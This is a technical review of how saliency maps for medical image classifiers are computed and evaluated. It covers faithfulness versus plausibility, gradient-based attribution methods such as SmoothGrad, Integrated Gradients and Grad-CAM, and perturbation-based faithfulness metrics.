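# Faithfulness and plausibility in the evaluation of saliency maps for medical images

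## What faithfulness and plausibility mean

A saliency map, or heat map, marks the parts of an image that, by some calculation, drove a computer's decision about it. In medicine the decision usually comes from an image classifier, a program that takes in the pixels of a scan and returns a number, called the class score, for each label it can assign, such as "stroke" or "normal". The label with the highest score becomes the prediction. The map gives each pixel or region a score for its importance to that prediction, and software overlays the result on the scan in colour. Researchers judge these maps on faithfulness, which is how accurately a map reflects what the classifier used, and plausibility, which is how well the map agrees with what a human expert considers relevant. The same methods for producing maps can rank differently on the two standards.

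In *Saliency-Bench*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) define a classifier $f$ that takes an image $I$ of $h \times w$ pixels and returns one score per class. A saliency method $E$ takes the image and the classifier and returns an array $S = E(I, f)$ with one value per pixel. The expert mask, which is not an input to $E$, is the set of pixels that a clinician has outlined as relevant to the diagnosis or finding. For the lung scans in this benchmark, up to four thoracic radiologists marked nodules, and a nodule counted if at least half of them agreed on it. For pancreatic tumours, a medical student drew the first outlines and a radiologist refined them.

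### From a lit-up lesion to a claim about the model

In *TrustNet*, Inamdar, Gudigar and colleagues (2026) built a small classifier that labels brain CT images as ischemic stroke (damage from an interrupted blood supply) or normal. They drew saliency maps for six randomly chosen images. Where the classifier correctly identified a stroke, the maps highlighted the visible infarct (the damaged tissue). The researchers concluded that the lesion drives the model's decision.

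That may well be true, but the conclusion holds only if the map shows what the model used and the model used what a doctor would use. A map that highlights an infarct supports the second claim only if the first is true. The same problem affects the explanation of missed strokes. The researchers inferred from diffuse or misplaced maps that the model had failed to recognise a subtle lesion, but a map that failed to show what the model used would look the same. They did have separate evidence for the first claim. When they masked the pixels that the maps ranked highest, the classifier's confidence dropped sharply within the first 20% to 40% of the masking.

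Other work infers faithfulness from plausibility with less support. *Deep Learning Multi-Modal Melanoma Detection* (2025) shows heat maps for one benign and one malignant skin lesion, describes them as showing what the model sees, and treats the model as more reliable because it seems to focus on the lesion's border, as a dermatologist would. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026) found that five of the 14 studies they reviewed had checked their explanations only for plausibility.

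Faithfulness is how closely the region a saliency map marks matches the region of the scan the model used, and plausibility is how closely it matches the region a doctor would mark. Readers of a map usually want to know how the region the model used compares with the one a doctor would mark, and the map can show this only to the extent that it is faithful.

Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, measured all three comparisons on 1,345 mammogram views that contained a cancer. In 94% to 99% of views, removing the pixels a map ranked highest lowered the malignancy score more than removing the pixels it ranked lowest. This is a weak test, but passing it shows that the maps carried some information about the classifiers. However, the peak of the maps from Grad-CAM, a widely used saliency method, fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer for only 44% of lesions in dense breasts and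 58% of those in other breasts. Jaheen also filled in the lesions with surrounding tissue and found that the classifiers relied on the lesions less in dense breasts. Differences in the kinds of lesion explained about half or more of the gap between dense and other breasts, depending on the method and the score, but some of the maps' apparent defect probably comes from the classifiers.

### The two definitions

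The most commonly used definitions come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about language software. It defines plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper gives the example of a separate program that learns from human-written explanations to justify each of a model's decisions. Its output may be very convincing, but nothing ensures that it reflects how the model decided.

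*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) applies both definitions to medical scans almost unchanged. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) defines faithfulness for images more exactly. It says the explanation should identify all regions that substantially influence the model's output, and no others. A map can therefore fail by leaving out some of these regions or by adding regions that played no part. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Oana-Maria Camburu, who warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the task. For example, a map that traces a tumour perfectly gives the right medical reason for the diagnosis even if the model didn't use the tumour.

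The terminology is not standardized. Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" for what Zhang and colleagues call "alignment" and other authors call "persuasiveness". Faithfulness is also called "fidelity" and has several other names.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgments of an explanation's quality. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. They can report whether it convinces them, which is plausibility. The same rule applies to labels that humans supply in advance, since these encode what the model *should* do, and an explanation has to work for wrong predictions too. If a classifier reports a stroke on a healthy scan, the faithful map marks whatever misled the classifier, which no radiologist would have outlined. Jin and colleagues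 conclude that expert masks, which are labels of this kind, cannot measure faithfulness.

An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a text classifier by highlighting random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output.

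They insist on this for a practical reason. Suppose a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case. A doctor reading a heat map is in much the same position.

### Four combinations

A map can be faithful, plausible, both or neither. The last column shows how each kind of map would compare with an expert mask.

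| The map is | Medical illustration | Agreement with the expert mask |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and plausible | A stroke classifier uses the infarct on a CT image, and the map marks the infarct | High |
| Plausible but not faithful | The map of a breast MRI marks the lesion, but masking the lesion hardly changes the class score | High |
| Faithful but not plausible | A COVID-19 classifier uses a letter "R" printed on the chest X-ray, and the map marks the letter | Low |
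| Neither | A mammography classifier uses a mass, and the map marks healthy tissue elsewhere in the breast | Low |

Comparing a saliency map with an expert mask can show whether the map is plausible but not whether it is faithful, because the comparison does not involve the model.

A saliency map can be plausible without being faithful. Poolpol and colleagues point out that a heat map may overlap a lesion because of the image's structure, the preprocessing, or the network's built-in tendencies. In their experiment on breast MRI, most class-specific methods marked the lesion in malignant cases, but the methods scored very differently when the researchers suppressed the marked regions and recorded the model's confidence.

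The "R" comes from *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, where a Grad-CAM map highlighted the letter that marks the patient's right side. The letter appears on only some X-rays, and the paper suggests several ways it could have become more common among COVID-19 patients, such as the machines in use at hard-hit hospitals. A feature like this, which predicts the label in a dataset but isn't medically relevant to it, is called a shortcut. On its own, a highlighted "R" is no better as evidence than a highlighted infarct, because in both cases someone has to show that the map is faithful. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, had evidence beyond the maps. The classifiers they examined appeared accurate but then failed in new hospitals, as one would expect of models that had learned confounding factors instead of disease.

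A low score against the mask is as ambiguous as a high one. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell three types of brain tumour apart on MRI. It labelled about 95% of the pituitary tumours correctly, but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the tumour in only about 7% of those images. Either the classifier used something other than the tumour, or it used the tumour and the maps failed to show this. The first is a real possibility, since earlier work had shown that information outside the tumour predicts tumour type in this dataset, but Akter and colleagues rightly don't choose between the two explanations on the evidence they have.

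Real maps also don't always fit a single row of the table. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) shows maps of correct predictions that highlight the lower lungs and the margins of the heart, but also monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. A map that highlights areas outside the lesion isn't always a sign of a problem. Pesapane and colleagues note that a model predicting cancer years ahead may legitimately use the general character of the breast tissue, which lesion masks don't capture.

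*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) goes further and argues that implausible explanations are the valuable ones. In the "R" example, a developer who sees the letter highlighted and confirms that the model relies on it has found a fault to fix. But the argument holds only for implausible maps that are faithful. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg object to plausibility as a design goal because it belongs with justification and persuasion, and they call its pursuit an ethical issue.

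### The missing answer key

For most tasks in medical imaging, researchers can check a program against known answers. For example, they can compare a program's tumour outlines with a radiologist's. They have no known answers for checking whether a saliency map is faithful. A developer can print every learned weight in the classifier and every intermediate value for a given scan, but even TrustNet, which is small, has about 660,000 weights, and nobody has a way to translate all those numbers into a statement about which pixels the prediction rested on. A saliency map attempts that translation. If researchers already had the correct translation to check the map against, they could show it to the doctor instead.

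Experimenters can plant a feature that determines the label in synthetic images, as Jin and colleagues did with brain tumours. They then know what the model should use, which is close to knowing what it does use but not the same. On ordinary patient scans, they don't even know what the model should use.

Every faithfulness score is therefore a proxy, and each rests on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg sort the existing tests accordingly:

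- Some tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method fails if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions.
- Others assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method fails if its explanation changes while the input and the output barely do.
- Tests of heat maps mostly assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. A heat map then amounts to a claim that anyone can check, by erasing the parts it ranks highest and seeing whether the decision changes.

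Perturbation tests on medical images, which mask or restore pixels in the order a saliency map ranks them, belong to the last group. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the independence assumption, and it is doubtful for scans. Radiologists look for asymmetry between the left and right breast, and a model that did the same would depend on pairs of regions, neither of which would matter much alone.

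Plausibility is easier to measure because researchers can ask the people whose judgment matters. Jin and colleagues had six neurosurgeons rate how closely the highlighted areas matched their clinical judgment. More often, researchers use proxies. *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes scores that count the important pixels inside a human-drawn mask, and *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares maps with records of where people looked in the same image. When Liu and colleagues tuned the maps of image classifiers to resemble human gaze, plausibility rose and faithfulness fell. A mask shows what a few annotators outlined under a particular rule, which is narrower than what would convince a doctor.

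Jacovi and Goldberg argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so some input will always expose a mismatch, and a researcher who sets out to prove a method unfaithful will succeed without learning much. They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks, or kinds of input. A method might be good enough for large masses on one mammography classifier and useless for fine calcifications. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* is stricter and advises researchers not to claim faithfulness until someone has solved the problem of ground truth. That would prevent much overclaiming, but if real scans can never have a ground truth, it would also rule out claims of faithfulness permanently. The graded view fits better with tests that return a number. Its weakness is that Jacovi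 and Goldberg don't provide a scale, and they leave the field to work out when a method is faithful enough to be useful.

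## How saliency maps are computed

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients dominate the medical imaging literature. Both methods and most of their competitors start from gradients, which measure how a classifier's output responds to small changes. They process the gradients differently, so two correctly computed maps of the same prediction can rank the same pixels in opposite orders.

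In the formulas below, $x$ is the image, $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, and $f_c(x)$ is the classifier's score for class $c$. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

### Gradients at the image

The simplest map, the plain gradient, gives each pixel the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel's brightness:

$$M_i(x) = \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

If a pixel has a value of 4 in the saliency map, brightening that pixel by 0.001 would raise the class score by about 0.004. The software computes all the values in one backward pass through the network, and the user has no parameters to set. Some papers call this method "vanilla gradient" or "backpropagation".

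Plain gradient maps look noisy, with bright pixels scattered across the image. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, looked for the reason by adding noise to a photograph, so little that a person could not see the difference. They then followed the gradient of a single pixel along the line from the original to the noisy version. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient fluctuated strongly. They suggested that a local average would be more meaningful than the gradient at any one point. SmoothGrad computes this average from $n$ noisy copies of the image:

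$$\text{SmoothGrad}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_i(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The noise level $\sigma$ sets how far the averaged copies can stray from the original image, and $n$ sets how precise the average is. Smilkov and colleagues recommended a $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They chose these settings by eye because they had no ground truth to score the maps against. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings, with 5% to 20% noise and about 50 copies. Medical experiments often use fewer copies. Kowsar and colleagues average 25, and Brocki, Marchadour and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography*, average 15.

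Averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of a scan gives the same result as averaging the copies' class scores and then taking the gradient. SmoothGrad therefore estimates the gradient of a different function, the classifier's average score over noisy versions of the scan. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call such a function a surrogate and argue that using it increases smoothness but reduces faithfulness to the original network.

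The noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid range (about half the copies of a black pixel get a negative brightness), and *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the remaining grain in SmoothGrad maps to these invalid values. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) shows that in convolutional networks, the standard type for images, noise in the input can also shift the highlighted areas sideways. Averaging the shifted maps spreads a small spot over the surrounding area.

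Squared SmoothGrad, a variant that Brocki and colleagues also tested, squares each gradient before averaging:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}^2_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_i(x + \varepsilon_k)^2$$

Squaring the gradients before averaging them can reverse the ranking of two pixels. Suppose one pixel has a gradient of 1 in every noisy copy, and another has a gradient of +2 in half the copies and −2 in the other half. SmoothGrad gives them 1 and 0, while squared SmoothGrad gives them 1 and 4. The mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so squared SmoothGrad counts as importance the fluctuation that SmoothGrad averages out. If the fluctuations are meaningless, as Smilkov and colleagues suspected, that is a defect. But a pixel whose effect changes sign from copy to copy does affect the model's output, and SmoothGrad scores it close to zero.

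### Gradients along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients, which compares the scan with a reference image $x'$, usually a black one. The user first creates a series of $m$ images that change gradually from the reference to the scan. With a black reference, these are dimmed versions of the scan. The software computes the gradient at each of them, averages the gradients for each pixel, and multiplies the average by the pixel's difference from the reference:

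$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f_c\!\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

The sum approximates an integral, so $m$ affects only its accuracy. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. Brocki and colleagues used 25 steps, and Kowsar and colleagues used 50.

The values over all pixels add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, the difference between the class score of the scan and that of the reference. This property is called completeness, and plain gradients lack it. Users can check whether they have taken enough steps by comparing the sum of the values with the difference in score. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of the values. A pixel with a value of 0.02 accounts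 for 0.02 of the difference in score.

Black-and-white Integrated Gradients uses a white image as a second reference alongside the black one. Expected Gradients replaces the fixed reference with $m$ images drawn at random from the training set. For each drawn image $r^{(k)}$, the software picks one random point on the path to the scan, at a fraction $\alpha_k$ of the way, and averages the results:

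$$\text{EG}_i(x) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} M_i\!\left(r^{(k)} + \alpha_k\,(x - r^{(k)})\right)\left(x_i - r^{(k)}_i\right)$$

$M_i$ is again the plain gradient, and a larger $m$ gives a steadier map. This method compares the scan with other patients' scans, which makes more clinical sense than comparing it with a black rectangle. However, the images along each path blend two patients' scans, and the classifier has probably never seen anything like them.

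### Two worked examples

For example, the output of the one-input model $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ rises with $x$ until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At $x = 2$ a small change in $x$ doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is 0. SmoothGrad hardly helps, because with a $\sigma$ of 0.3 fewer than one noisy copy in 2,000 would fall below 1, where the gradient is 1. Integrated Gradients with a reference of 0 averages the gradient over the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 along the first half and 0 along the second, so the average is ½, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 between input and reference gives 1. This equals the output's increase from 0 to 1, which is entirely due to $x$ because the model has no other input.

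Sundararajan and colleagues use this function, written in another form, to argue against plain gradients. They say an attribution method must give some credit to an input if changing it alone changes the output. A similar problem could arise with a medical classifier that is already certain about a large tumour. Slightly brightening or darkening the tumour would barely affect the class score, so a plain gradient map might fail to highlight the tumour even though the prediction depends on it.

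The second example has two inputs and no flat region. Let $f = 3a + b$, with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 2$, so the output is 2.3.

| | Value for $a$ | Value for $b$ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3 | 1 | $a$ |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 1 | $a$ |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 2 = 2 | $b$ |

The methods disagree even on this simple, transparent model, and both rankings are correct because they measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in each input, which is three times as large for $a$ as for $b$. Integrated Gradients measures how much each input contributes to the difference between the output and its value at zero, and $b$ contributes 2 of that 2.3. A developer who worries that slight changes in a scan might flip the diagnosis needs local sensitivity. A doctor who asks why this patient's score is so high needs contributions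 relative to a reference, and has to know which reference was used.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, draw the same conclusion from a survey of 105 works. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting maps is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers.

Even "contribution" has more than one reasonable definition. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, evaluated at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$ with a reference of zero for both. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input along the entire path from the reference. The Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from research on cost sharing, attributes half to each input, because the output would stay at 0 if either input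 did. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective". A classifier that compares the left and right breast would raise the same problem.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes gradients inside the network instead of at the pixels. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each location. Filters in late layers respond to complex patterns, such as parts of objects, but their grids are coarse. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, where Selvaraju and colleagues expected the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail.

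Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the response of filter $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of a grid with $Z$ cells. Grad-CAM first gives each filter a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score over all cells of its feature map:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

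Suppose a network has two filters, with weights of 0.4 and −0.6. In a cell where they respond with strengths of 5 and 2, the total is 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. If only the second filter responds, with a strength of 2, the total is −1.2, which the software sets to 0. The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the scan by interpolating between cells.

The user's main choice in Grad-CAM is which layer to use. In the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, the last convolutional layer has a grid of 14 × 14 cells, so on a scan of 224 × 224 pixels each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels. Each cell also draws on a wider area of the scan than it covers. Grad-CAM gives each filter a single weight for the whole scan, so the shape of the highlighted area depends on where the filters respond. If a filter responds to two similar spots and the classifier uses only one of them, Grad-CAM may highlight both.

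### Sign, reference and grain

Three properties of these maps affect their scores in evaluations.

| Method | Negative values | Score of a fully black pixel | Grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Yes | Any value | Single pixels, very noisy |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | Any value | Single pixels, smoother |
| Squared SmoothGrad | No | Zero or above | Single pixels, smoother |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | Yes | Always zero | Single pixels |
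| Integrated Gradients, black and white | Yes | Any value, through the white reference | Single pixels |
| Expected Gradients | Yes | Any value, depending on the training images | Single pixels |
| Grad-CAM | No | Zero or above | Coarse regions |

**Sign.** A negative gradient means that darkening the pixel would raise the class score, which isn't evidence against the class. In an example from Smilkov and colleagues, a classifier that recognises balls would have positive gradients for a white ball on a dark background and negative gradients for a dark ball on a bright background. Similarly, a tumour may be bright on one type of MRI and dark on another. In Integrated Gradients, a negative value means that the pixel lowered the score relative to the reference. This seems more like evidence against the class, but it also needs careful interpretation. When Sundararajan and colleagues explained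 a classifier for diabetic eye disease, the rims of the retinal lesions received positive values and their interiors negative ones. They took this to mean that the network focuses on the boundary of the lesion.

Researchers often take absolute values, so the map shows how much each pixel mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the score. On the retinal image, the whole lesion would then be highlighted instead of just the rim. The values of Integrated Gradients also no longer add up to the difference in score. Keeping the signs causes a different problem when a test ranks pixels from the highest value to the lowest, because strongly negative pixels end up below pixels that have no effect. Brocki and colleagues considered it unclear in advance how meaningful the signs are, and scored their maps both with and without them.

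The sign of a pixel's value also depends on how the classifier's output is encoded. The network in their experiment has a single output, near 0 for scans without a contrast agent and near 1 for scans with one. A pixel that supports the prediction "without" therefore lowers the output. For Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients, they flipped signs where necessary so that a positive value always meant that the pixel supported the prediction.

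Integrated Gradients scores each pixel by multiplying its average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference in brightness between the scan and a reference image. If the reference is black, a black pixel scores zero no matter how much the classifier relies on it. Smilkov and colleagues point out that such a map could never highlight a black ball on a white background. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, and a collapsed lung shows up partly as a dark area without the usual markings, so the map could miss the region that matters. Dark grey pixels also get low scores. With the same average gradient, a pixel with a brightness of 0.05 gets one-sixteenth of the score of a pixel at 0.8.

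With a white reference, white pixels rather than black ones get a value of zero, and the rest of the map can change too. For $f = 3a + b$, with the model and input unchanged, moving the reference from zero to $a = 1$, $b = 1$ changes the value assigned to $a$ from 0.3 to −2.7 and the value assigned to $b$ from 2 to 1. The variable $b$ still ranks first by signed value, but $a$ now ranks first by absolute value.

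Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a reference that has a class score near zero and contains no signal. For photographs of objects, a black image meets both conditions. This is less clear for scans, because a black image isn't a scan of a healthy patient, and a classifier with only two labels has to assign it to one of them. A reference of all zeros may not be black, since many networks first subtract the average brightness from each image, which makes zero a shade of grey.

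Saliency methods differ in how much detail their maps show. The pixel-level methods can give neighbouring pixels very different values, so their maps often look like scattered dots. Grad-CAM produces smooth blobs. XRAI, which averages pixel scores over segments of the image, lies in between. A calcification five pixels wide would fill less than a tenth of a 16 × 16-pixel cell of Grad-CAM's grid, so Grad-CAM could at best show its approximate location. For a large area of inflamed lung, a blob may be detailed enough for a doctor.

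### Current variants and the causes of noise

Kowsar and colleagues compared 11 methods on photographs and on ten medical datasets. The older methods in this section are still in use, and most of the newer ones modify Integrated Gradients:

- Guided Integrated Gradients adapts the path as it goes, changing the pixels with small gradients first in order to avoid regions where gradients are noisy.
- Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred version of the scan and sharpens it step by step, so it needs no black image.
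- IG-IDGI keeps only the part of each gradient that points in a locally important direction and discards the rest as noise.
- A hybrid averages the Integrated Gradients maps of several noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does with plain gradients.

Researchers continue to propose new paths. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) builds up the image from its main structures to its details. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, average over many references along the straight line to the image, which gives more weight to gradients close to the image. For $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, evenly spread references give 0.25, compared with 0 for the plain gradient and 1 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. The choice of path therefore determines which parts of the model's behaviour the map includes, as *Attribution via Distributional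 Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) also argues.

None of these variants has proved best overall. Kowsar and colleagues averaged each method's rank over six measures, and a different method came first for each of three networks. The exact ranks are uncertain because the paper and its supplement disagree. For example, Grad-CAM's average rank on photographs with ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, is 2.67 in the paper and 4.50 in the supplement. But the detailed results in the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* support the general finding. With ResNet-50 networks, SmoothGrad came first on one set of retinal scans, IG-IDGI on blood cells, the hybrid on one set of abdominal CT images and the plain gradient on one set of tissue slides.

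Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the noise was an artefact or a true picture of a network that relies on scattered pixels. Later work attributes much of the noise to the network itself. Kowsar and colleagues cite research on "gradient shattering", which found that in deep networks the gradients at neighbouring inputs become less related with each layer, until they resemble white noise. These networks use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so it bends sharply at zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks that differed only in how sharp this bend was, using small photographs and pictures of clothing. On average, networks with a sharper bend produced grainier plain gradient maps. Other work attributes the noise to pooling, the step in which convolutional networks shrink their grids. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*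 (2026) reports this explanation and a method, FORGrad, that filters fine-grained noise out of the gradients.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies rapid variations in a model's output, and that averaging over altered copies of the image dampens them. A grainy map may therefore exaggerate real variations in the output. Averaging makes the map easier to read, but it can also remove fine detail that the classifier uses.

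If the network causes the noise, one remedy is to train it differently. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained networks on images altered to mislead them. The saliency maps became sparser, and when they also smoothed the feature maps inside the network, 65 participants rated the explanations as more trustworthy. But on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this training cut accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5%, and adding the smoothing recovered only 0.3 points. A hospital also can't use this approach to explain a classifier it already has, because retraining produces a different classifier.

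## Measuring faithfulness by masking pixels

A saliency map ranks the pixels of a scan. If the ranking is faithful, destroying the pixels at the top should change the classifier's output more than destroying those at the bottom. Perturbation tests check this in five steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their scores in the map.
2. Mask a small share of them, starting at one end of the ranking, by writing a replacement value such as 0 into each pixel.
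3. Run the classifier on the altered scan and record its output.
4. Mask the next share and run the classifier again, until none of the original pixels remain.
5. Plot the output against the share of masked pixels and calculate an area from the curve.

The tests don't use an expert mask, so researchers can apply them to wrong predictions as well as right ones. Most depend only on how the map ranks the pixels, so doubling every value in a map would not change its score.

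### Fidelity

Brocki and colleagues ran the procedure twice on chest CT images, masking another 2.5% of the pixels at each step. One run started with the most important pixels and the other with the least important. They recorded the classifier's accuracy over the whole test set and took the area between the two curves, which they call fidelity:

$$F = \int_0^1 \left[A_{\text{least}}(p) - A_{\text{most}}(p)\right] dp$$

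Here $p$ is the share of masked pixels, $A_{\text{least}}$ is the accuracy when the least important pixels go first, and $A_{\text{most}}$ is the accuracy when the most important go first. The following accuracies are invented, for a classifier with two labels:

| Share of pixels masked | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
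| Least important first | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives areas of about 0.59 and 0.84, so the fidelity is 0.25. The curves always meet at both ends, where the scan is either intact or fully masked. A random ranking scores about zero because masking from either end has about the same effect, and reversing this map's ranking would give −0.25. Jaheen's check on mammograms, which compared the effects of removing the top and the bottom of the ranking, was a yes-or-no version of this measure.

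Accuracy changes only when the classifier's diagnosis changes. If masking lowers its confidence in a correct diagnosis from 0.99 to 0.55, accuracy stays the same. An accuracy curve therefore needs many scans and can't score a single patient's map. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, kept the two runs but recorded the class score, which changes with each masking step.

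### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the most widely used scores, deletion and insertion. To calculate the deletion score, the software sets the highest-ranked pixels to zero, a batch at a time, and records the classifier's confidence in the label it originally predicted. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against the fraction of pixels removed, so a low score is good. If the first row of the table above showed confidences instead of accuracies, the deletion score would be 0.59. To calculate the insertion score, the software starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the sharp pixels, highest-ranked first. The confidence should rise quickly, so a high score is good.

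Petsiuk and colleagues blur the background in the insertion test because restoring an oval patch on a plain background could make a classifier predict a balloon, whatever the patch contains. Blurring avoids the sharp edges that cause this. In the deletion test, they black out pixels instead. Blurring a small patch would have little effect because a good classifier fills in the missing detail from the surroundings.

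They used the scores to evaluate their new saliency method, RISE, which dims random parts of an image thousands of times and gives high values to the pixels that were visible when the model's confidence stayed high. On photographs, with a ResNet-50 network, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE has an advantage in the deletion test because both set parts of the image to zero, but it also scored better on insertion, which uses blur.

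In *SIDU*, Muddamsetty, Jahromi and Moeslund (2020) applied both scores to 1,028 retinal photographs that a classifier had sorted into good and bad quality. Their own method, SIDU, had a deletion score of 0.48, and RISE had 0.60. On everyday photographs, the two methods had scored about 0.13 each. The retinal scores are probably higher mainly because the classifier had only two labels. Its confidence is divided between those two even when the image is completely black, whereas with 1,000 labels, a classifier's confidence in any one of them can fall almost to zero. A deletion score of 0.48 is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a random pixel ranking on the same photographs.

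Deletion and insertion can also favour different maps. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, where the extra area brings back secondary evidence. The paper prefers deletion because its early steps test the classifier on images close to the real one, while insertion starts far from it. In the ImageNet results of *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), SmoothGrad beat Integrated Gradients on insertion (0.34 against 0.27) but lost narrowly on deletion (0.033 against 0.029). The spreads reported with these averages are much larger than the gaps, so neither result shows which method is more faithful.

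### Removing regions

Neighbouring pixels in a scan carry much the same information. Masking one of them removes little, because the classifier can still read the others. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, avoid this problem by removing whole regions. The software divides the image into segments of similar pixels, ranks the segments by their average value in the map, and masks them one after another. In the form that *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) gives, the score for $N$ images is

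$$\text{IROF} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{AOC}\!\left(\frac{f_c(x_n^{(1)})}{f_c(x_n)}, \ldots, \frac{f_c(x_n^{(L)})}{f_c(x_n)}\right)$$

where $x_n^{(l)}$ is image $n$ without its $l$ top-ranked segments, $L$ is the number of segments, and AOC is the area over the curve. A high score is good.

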